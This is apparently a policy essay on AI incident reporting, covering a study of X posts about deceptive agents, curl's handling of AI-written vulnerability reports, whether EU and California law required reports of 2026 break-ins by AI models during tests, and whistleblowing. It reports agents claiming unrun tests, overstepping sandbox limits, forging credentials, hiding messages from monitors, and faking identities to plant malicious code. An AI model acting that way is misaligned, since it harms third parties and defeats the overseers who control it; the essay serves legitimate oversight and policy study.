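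The rule is also most likely to exclude the most important cases. For example, an agent that reports running tests it never ran may have lost track of what it had done or may have hidden a failure, and the transcript could look the same either way. Deception will look more like a mistake as AI systems get better at deceiving people. Like the Robertson Panel's rule on the burden of proof, this rule works better for deciding what to claim publicly than for deciding what to investigate.

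Nobody seems to have checked whether the filters removed genuine cases. The study reports no random sample of the 3,208,530 posts that the first model removed, or of the 182,525 that scored below 5. The irrelevant posts among the 52 aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose them. Even if only one in 10,000 of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second described a genuine case, the filters would have discarded about 500 genuine posts, compared with the 895 they kept.

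### Did deceptive behaviour increase fivefold?

The study's best-known finding is that incidents rose much faster than talk about them.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Reports that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The rise in incidents is far too large to be a random fluctuation, and a change in scoring standards is unlikely to explain it. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so it must have scored the October posts after that, presumably with the same instructions.

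But the 4.9 overstates how much is left to explain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also estimated the growth after allowing for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI, and their estimate fell from about 47% a month to about 27%. Over the roughly four months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, the lower rate compounds to growth of about 2.6 times, compared with 4.8 times at the higher rate.

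The remaining increase could have several causes, most of which the researchers mention. For example, if use doubled and users became one and a half times as likely to post a clear screenshot, reported incidents would triple without any change in how agents behave.

**Growing use of agents** probably explains much of the increase in reports. Several widely used agents came out during the study, including OpenClaw in November. With more use, more people would actually have their files deleted, even if no agent had become less reliable. The study has no usage figures, so it cannot calculate a rate of incidents. AI developers could supply those figures.

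As people moved from chatbots to agents, more posts might have reached a score of 5 simply because they were better documented. A coding agent leaves a written record of its commands, which a user can easily photograph, and the scoring prompt describes transcripts as "gold". The model recorded the type of evidence in each post, so the researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the share scoring 5 or more also rose among posts with full transcripts.

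General interest in the subject can't account for all of the growth in incidents, since they rose faster than either measure of general discussion. But a famous case can prompt people to post about similar experiences they otherwise wouldn't have shared. The matplotlib affair and the deletion of Yue's emails both happened in the last month of the study. Merging removed repeated accounts of those two events, but not posts about other events that people wrote because of them. Comparing the days just before and after each story became public would give some idea of the effect.

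Fake posts could account for some of the rise, but it is hard to believe that they account for all of it, because 254 of the 319 incidents in the last month would have to be fake for the true number to have stayed at 65. Researchers could check whether incidents with public links to the conversation, which are harder to fake than screenshots, grew at the same rate. This test would cover only part of the data, because many agent sessions have no public link.

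AIID is little help in choosing between these explanations. Atherton (2026) counted 108 new entries from November to January, and the numbering implies 109 from February to April. The similar counts are weak evidence that nothing had changed, because the pace of new entries depends partly on how much the editors can process.

The study is good evidence that X users posted many more credible accounts of agents acting against users' wishes. More such events probably occurred too, because more people were using agents. The study is much weaker evidence that a typical agent had become more deceptive, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot reliably track that.

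Later figures also suggest that the growth did not continue at the same pace. The observatory that grew out of the study found more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Growth of 47% a month would have produced almost 2,000 by then. Unless the observatory had changed its method, June's total must have been roughly half that of the study's last month. The popularity of the topic may also have contributed to July's rise. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) complained in early September of months of talk about "rogue" agents. The OECD's monitor had picked up a news story about the July count and recorded all 300 or so incidents as one.

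## Machine-written security reports and the maintainers who receive them

The people who maintain open-source software now receive security reports written by language models, whereas in the search of posts on X, a language model sorted reports written by people. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. The reports concern *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could use, so the base rate here is the share of submissions that describe a real vulnerability.

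### Why curl stopped paying

In 2019 curl began paying bounties for real vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many projects. For years more than 15% of submissions were real, but by July 2025 that year's share was about 5%, according to curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. He classed about 20% of submissions as AI slop, meaning worthless reports written by a language model.

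Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. When 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities, the team spent about 30 to 240 person-hours for each real one, compared with 10 to 80 at 15%. Most of the team did not work on curl full time.

Discarding the 20% of reports that were obvious slop without reading them would not have helped curl much, because the share of real reports among those left would have been about 6%, up from 5%. The other invalid reports, about three-quarters of all submissions, showed no clear sign of being written by AI, though Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent them.

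curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, blamed AI slop, worse reports from people, and reporters who insisted that their findings were critical but rarely helped to fix anything. He hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to make things up. But he also wrote that other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the same year, which suggests that money was not the whole explanation.

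### Good and bad reports through the same channel

People using AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl before the bounty ended. In October 2025 the maintainers finished checking 809 potential issues from two such tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% (roughly 120) were real problems, and the maintainers fixed them, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October.

According to Stenberg's weekly email of 13 December 2025, curl received six reports through HackerOne that week, of which two were clearly slop and one described a real vulnerability. It was the third vulnerability waiting for curl's next release, and people had found all three with AI tools. A rule against AI reports would have kept out the two worthless reports that week, along with the only one known to be real.

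The reports later improved. curl briefly took reports through GitHub, a site that hosts code, then returned to HackerOne in March 2026. By April, 15 to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, even though almost all reports involved AI, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

His view changed as the reports did. In January he was still promising to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who sent slop. In early April he said the slop tsunami had become a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By autumn he objected to calling AI reports slop, because they were typically accurate, though much too long. He wrote on the blog that carries *curl on OSS-Scanner* that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI, so ignoring such reports would have meant ignoring real vulnerabilities.

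It is hard to say how much the end of the bounty contributed, because the models were improving at the same time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) credits the models, which went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. After the payments stopped, reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate, so most reporters evidently did not need the money.

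In mid-2025 an AI-sounding report may well have been less likely than others to be real, and banning such reports would have saved the maintainers some time. A year later the same ban would have blocked nearly every real finding, and the maintainers might not have noticed the change because they were no longer reading those reports.

### What each filter costs an honest newcomer

The curl team used several filters against bad reports and rejected another, the deposit. The costs to newcomers in the table are partly inferred.

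| Filter | Use at curl | Weakness | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | Rejected | Payments and refunds across borders make work for the project | Has to risk money to help |
| Reputation score | HackerOne lowers it when a project rejects a report | A spammer can open a new account | Starts with no record, just like the spammer's new account |
| Ban | Used against slop | A spammer can open a new account | Could lose access after trusting a chatbot once |
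| Public ridicule | Used against slop | Means little to someone with a throwaway account | Risks embarrassment under their own name |
| Reproducible test | Automatic for code changes, common in reports | Shows that a fault is real, but not that it matters | Once needed real skill, now needs an AI tool |

A deposit makes sense only alongside a reward. Let *v* be the chance that a report is real, *B* the bounty and *D* a deposit that the project returns only for real reports. The reporter gains, on average,

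$$vB - (1-v)D$$

The average bounty at curl was about $1,150. With a $50 deposit, forfeited when a report is wrong, someone whose reports are real 1% of the time would lose an average of $38 per report, while someone who is right 15% of the time would gain $130. Without the bounty, the second person would lose $42.50 per report. An AI incident office that required a deposit but paid no bounty would therefore charge the people it most wants to hear from.

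Ridicule deters people with a reputation to lose, just as stigma deters pilots from reporting. Stenberg keeps a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (2025), which may help other projects recognise such reports. But he thought many of the senders believed they were helping.

Reproducible tests are the fairest of these filters. A *reproducer* is a short program or set of steps that triggers the fault. Stenberg writes that making one used to be hard but now takes "a prompt or two". A proposed change to curl's code has to pass about 200 automatic checks before anyone spends time on it.

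But maintainers still have to judge whether a reproducible fault is a vulnerability. In November 2026, OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that curl had joined, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. The maintainers confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The 11% isn't quite comparable with the 15% from spring, because curl had since raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability.

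### When too many reports are right

Better reports reduced the time wasted per real vulnerability but increased the total work. If the number of reports doubles and the share of real ones triples, maintainers have six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. On one day in May it received 18 reports, two months' worth at the rate of two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026.

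The maintainers responded by refusing all vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes immediate relief. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, though he thought it unlikely. The feared flood of reports did not come after reopening. In the first week, curl received seven reports, one of them real, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026. At the spring rate of more than one a day, July would have brought at least 30. Some reporters may have lost interest or taken their tools to other projects.

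Since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This means attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk because the maintainers are close to their limit and over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high", the level at which reports stay private.

The curl team can't skim the rest. One report this autumn was serious enough that they brought the next release forward by a few weeks, as Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

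### Anthropic's ledger and its critics

The same imbalance shows up across hundreds of projects. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find vulnerabilities in important software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
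| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reports did not all go through the same stages, because 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that many maintainers had asked for everything in bulk. Anthropic says that human review is what limits the pace.

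A week later, VulnCheck published a harsh assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the count against the dashboard and found that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had used the narrower of two counts. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed". The broader count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch.

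*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier review from the same company, put the wider count of patched findings at 421 in September. Maintainers patched about 208 more in the next two months, while Anthropic sent them roughly 2,800 new reports, about 13 for every patch. At that rate of patching, the 4,458 reported findings that remain would take more than three years to fix, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is smaller, since some of these findings will turn out to be mistaken or not worth fixing.

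VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people find flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries were repeats that Anthropic had failed to merge before listing them. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of the downside of delay.

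VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's reported true-positive rate of 94.2%. The figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix. It measures whether a bug exists. Curl's results were similar on that measure, since 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to real problems, but only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. An office that publishes an accuracy rate needs to state whether it counts all real bugs or only vulnerabilities, and who judged the findings.

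AI may eventually speed up repairs as well. The evidence so far is discouraging, though it comes from older models. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the software behaved, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Checking findings before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning project does this for every finding, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. However, he has an interest in reporting success, and maintainers may have had longer to respond to his reports.

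### What carries over to AI incidents

People will use chatbots to write up AI incidents too, and agents may file reports themselves. Polished prose would then not indicate whether a report is valid. Stenberg's preferred format, a short opening paragraph written by a person followed by the full technical report, would suit an AI office. The office would also need to plan for repairs, because another report is of little use to a developer that already receives 13 valid reports for every fault it fixes.

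Reproducibility carries over less well. A software flaw will usually appear again when someone runs the same steps on the same version. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer. If a behaviour occurs with probability *q* each time, the chance that *n* reruns all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 100 runs, an investigator has a 99% chance of missing it with one rerun and a 37% chance of missing it even with 100. It takes about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it. These figures assume identical conditions, including the model version, any hidden instructions and the contents of every file or website that the agent read. If an agent deleted someone's emails, investigators can't recreate those conditions unless somebody kept a copy of the original mailbox.

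These odds are another reason not to close an AI incident report after a failed rerun. They also mean that requiring users to supply a reproducer would exclude many honest reports. Even a successful rerun shows only that a model can behave as reported, not that it did so in the user's session. Instead of a reproducer, an office could ask the user for a session identifier and permission to get the log from the developer. Software could then confirm that the session exists before anyone reads the report, much as automatic checks screen code sent to curl.

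Closing its reporting form for a month would also be riskier for an AI office than it was for curl. If someone doesn't report a flaw in curl while the form is closed, someone else can still find it later, because the flaw stays in the code until somebody fixes it. An AI incident happens once, and the developer may have deleted the log of it by the time the form reopens.

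## Reporting laws for AI, tested on the incidents of 2026

SAFE would be voluntary, but AI developers already have some legal duties to report incidents. The legislators who wrote California's 2025 law listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers. In 2026 AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, but it is doubtful that any AI law required the developers to report the break-ins.

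### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or migration control. Their providers must report any "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
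- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

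California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
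3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 adopted the same definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers all three state laws.

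| Duty | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No. It starts to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. |
| EU, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, as announced when the governor signed it | No. It was due to start in January 2027. |
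| US, H.R. 9333 | None, because reporting would be voluntary | No. It is still a bill. |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties in that part of the Act. The delay gives the Commission time to finish its guidance on Article 73, which was still missing when Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out. The amendments also send some of these reports to the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

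Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are currently the main reporting laws for developers of the most capable models. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, National Law Review reports. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

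SB 53's reporting duty applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to METR (2026), most of the law's other duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Reports normally go to the Office of Emergency Services, but a developer that discovers an imminent danger must tell the police or another suitable authority.

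Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The form must also include the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Someone like Dwyer, whose coding agent seemed to forge his approval, could describe what happened but could hardly argue that it increased catastrophic risk.

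H.R. 9333 would be much broader. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House referred it to its science committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary reporting program, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* also mentions a national database. An "AI flaw" would include accidents, failures and misuse, even without malicious intent, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333*. That definition would probably cover every event described below.

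### Who noticed the break-ins

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed what agents had done in its own tests.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases | AISI's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself in mid-July. | Anthropic, when it searched old test records | AISI's security team, on 28 July |
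| What they first took it for | At OpenAI, a security problem in one internal service. At Hugging Face, an unknown outside attacker. | Mainly an operational failure | Unusual data transfers, which staff soon traced to an agent |
| When the developer or tester disclosed it | 21 July, two days after OpenAI's own alert and 11 days after agents began using Hugging Face accounts | Three on 30 July, six days after finding them. The fourth on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened. | 4 August, a week after the alert |
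| Who judged how serious it was | OpenAI, with outside advisers. METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. | Anthropic, with a METR investigation to follow | AISI, with a METR review planned |

OpenAI could have understood the problem earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July agents overloaded an internal service, and staff opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not realise that agents were using the service to pass messages to one another.

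Hugging Face had even less information. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement and that an autonomous agent had carried it out. It thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. It did not consider the real explanation, which was a developer's own test. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and told Hugging Face.

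A system that relied on victims to report would have missed at least two of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement led it to review 141,006 test runs, in which it found the break-ins, the earliest from April. It notified the three organisations affected, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing.

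Anthropic also changed its mind about what it had found. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blamed both. Anthropic's September assessment called the behaviour misaligned, meaning the models had acted in ways their developer did not intend. Researchers had rerun parts of the Claude Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

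The September assessment also disclosed the fourth case, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. The company found it only while preparing records for METR's outside review.

AISI was the quickest to recognise its own incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. They later found that agents had gone beyond the test's limits 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A volunteer who maintained the project rejected it, apparently before AISI's alert. The volunteer had good reason to be suspicious but could not have known that the code came from a government test.

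In each case, the organisation that ran the test was the first to judge how serious the incident was. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, for example, and OpenAI (2026) called its case "unprecedented". The organisations also arranged their own outside reviews, much as the Air Force commissioned the Condon study. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and let its staff share confidential information, which makes a whitewash harder. But a developer that didn't want a review could have chosen not to arrange one.

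### Did SB 53 require a report?

Three of SB 53's categories are easy to rule out. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone is hurt, and nobody is known to have been hurt in any of the incidents. The break-ins involved autonomous cyberattacks, and OpenAI's models arguably evaded its control, but the third category does not apply because no damage came anywhere near $1 billion. Stolen data would count towards that total, because the law's definition of property includes intangible property.

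That leaves deception, which has four requirements.

| Requirement | OpenAI's case | Anthropic's cases | AISI's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | Arguably | Little sign of it | It deceived other people |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Probably | Unlikely, because internet access had been left open by mistake | Unlikely, because AISI had allowed internet access |
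| The evaluation was not designed to elicit this | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| The event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputable | Disputable | Disputable |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these requirements to OpenAI's case in July. They doubted that it met all of them, partly because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to OpenAI's August account, agents forged administrator credentials on the company's own network. This strengthens the evidence of deception, because forging credentials is deceptive on an ordinary reading, even if the agents were only trying to pass a test.

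The law exempts an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack a practice target, and did not set out to see whether they would deceive the company or attack someone else. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exemption too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

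The last requirement is the hardest to judge. Arnold and Llerena thought a break-in with limited financial harm fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks of this kind. OpenAI could probably have defended either reporting the incident or not reporting it, and a reporting duty should leave less discretion to the company's lawyers.

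In practice, people have treated SB 53 as not applying to the July incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incidents fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling its failure to cover the OpenAI break-in a mistake.

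AISI's case exposes an odder gap in the law, which covers only deception of the developer. The agent in this case deceived a volunteer. The deception was the clearest of the three cases, with fake identities and an agent that edited its earlier posts to look harmless when somebody challenged it. If the same agent had lied to Anthropic to switch off a monitor, Anthropic might have had to report it even if nobody outside the company was affected.

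### Did EU law require one?

The EU definition doesn't require deception, but it does require harm. Nobody died or is known to have suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its machines, but a site for sharing AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was reversible.

The clause on fundamental rights fits better. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and in one of Anthropic's cases Claude downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If any of the data belonged to people in the EU, the incident might have breached data protection law. Deleting the records could also count as harm to property, but the database held only several hundred rows of live data, so the harm may not be "serious". Outsiders cannot settle either point without knowing whose data it was.

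Even a qualifying harm might not have triggered a duty to report. Article 73 did not yet apply, and Article 55's duties begin only once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part, so one could still argue that OpenAI had a duty to report. Anthropic's cases all occurred in evaluations of the kind it runs before release.

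The code of practice might have applied to OpenAI's case, since a break-in at another company is a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether the code's drafters meant to include breaches of other companies' systems. If the code did apply, the five-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's alert, would have fallen on 24 July, three days after OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI did file an EU report about a different case. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages. Outside researchers discovered the activity. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any harm, so The Next Web saw no obvious deadline for reporting. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have decided that filing was safer than arguing about the definition.

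### Should near misses count?

What OpenAI's team saw in late May is the best argument for a wider reporting duty. If developers had been required to report within 15 days whenever a model reached the internet without permission, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before agents began using Hugging Face accounts. An official with that report would also have had a reason to phone OpenAI on 16 July, when Hugging Face described an unknown AI attacker.

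A report might not have prevented the break-in. A state office could have filed it away unread, and OpenAI might have made the same repairs and resumed testing. The duty to report might have helped more inside the company, because the team that saw the agent online would have had to tell somebody responsible for legal reporting. The people handling the July outage could then have found the earlier sighting.

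The main objection is noise. Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff must check large numbers of automatic alerts. In its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. A closer automated review of the flagged transcripts found the four known break-ins and nothing else as serious, or one break-in for every 2.3 million flags. If the law required a report for every flag, the office would learn almost nothing from the reports.

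Too many warnings can also make reviewers careless. Anthropic checked its model training environments and found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false positives. Too many near-miss reports could have the same effect on a regulator, much as the Robertson Panel feared that UFO reports would distract air defence staff from a real attack.

But a near-miss duty does not have to apply to raw flags. Arnold and Llerena propose a broad duty to report with light requirements, and would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. The broad duty would include unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. In urgent cases, a developer could send a simple notice and add the details after dealing with the problem. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring proof of deception or increased risk at the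 outset, because investigators often need the report to establish either one.

Anthropic's change of mind supports them. If the law had required reports only of misaligned behaviour, the company could honestly have decided in July that it had nothing to report, and in September that it did. The Air Force's 1954 regulation avoided this problem by requiring bases to report what witnesses had seen without waiting to learn the cause.

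An AI law could likewise require reports of events that staff can confirm from records. A developer might have to send a notice within days whenever a model acts on an outsider's system without permission. A quarterly summary would probably be enough for near misses, where a model got past a restriction but affected nobody outside the company. California already requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and it could require those summaries to cover near misses too. The cases disclosed this summer would have led to tens of urgent notices at most, counting the few accounts on other services that OpenAI's models also used.

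A wider reporting duty could still discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth case only because it kept searching, and a company that kept no transcripts would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for the underlying assessments and letting companies submit anonymised totals, so that a thorough search does not count against them. Minimum standards seem more important, because anonymity does not help if a company has kept no records.

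Two bills in Congress show how much the wording matters. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require reports of some events that cause no injury, such as a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that it covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", a limit that would exclude every break-in discussed here. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover attempts to evade human oversight and require companies to report to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS. PolicyRisk says it would also prevent material created only for a report from being used as evidence against the company. That protection resembles the one for pilots who report to NASA, but the bill also includes fines of up to $2 million per violation.

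### What the public can learn, and when

Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. Officials can pass them to legislators, the governor and the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) reports that the copies they receive may have trade secrets removed. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

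That first annual report could easily give readers false reassurance. If no developer thought its break-in met the definition, the report might show no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though AI models broke into several organisations that year. The office could reduce this risk by also stating how many reports it received, how many it judged not to qualify and which requirement those reports failed.

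Combined figures also arrive late. If OpenAI had told only the state about its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the public would have had to wait more than five months, until at least January 2027, for the state's figures, and those might have counted the incident without naming OpenAI. Hugging Face would presumably still have published its own account, but readers would not have known whose models were responsible.

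EU reports are confidential too, and in the wiki case the Commission would not say when OpenAI had filed its report, so outsiders cannot check whether the company reported "without undue delay". Disclosing the filing date seems unlikely to do harm, even if there may be good reasons to withhold a report's contents during an inquiry.

Confidentiality protects people in some of these cases. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to avoid exposing the organisations its models had attacked, and published only the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. Protecting those organisations is a reason to delay or redact parts of an account, but it seldom justifies hiding that an incident happened.

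Secrecy between governments is harder to defend. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, even though the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security. They point out that the EU's AI Act already allows confidentiality agreements with other countries, so American officials might learn about an American company's incident from the EU.

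For now, the fullest accounts come from companies that chose to publish them. Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET called for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI released a full technical report on 26 August. In the accompanying summary, it said whether it had seen similar behaviour before, a question Arnold and Llerena had raised in July. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to answer that question. The state's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use.

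In September OpenAI went further and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This is more than any current law clearly requires, but the company can change the framework or decide that a case falls outside it. Companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that don't. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face break-in, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, and it was unclear whether their competitors had avoided such failures or kept them quiet. If every developer had to publish a short notice of each confirmed break-in, with the date and the kind of system involved, honest companies would no longer be at that disadvantage.

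## Whistleblower channels for AI company staff

Companies write the incident reports that these laws require, so if a company omits something, its staff may be the only people who know. A *whistleblower* is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger, either within the organisation or to outsiders. Senator Coons's office (2025) argued for a federal whistleblower law on the grounds that tech companies know far more than regulators about the risks of their products.

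### OpenAI in 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

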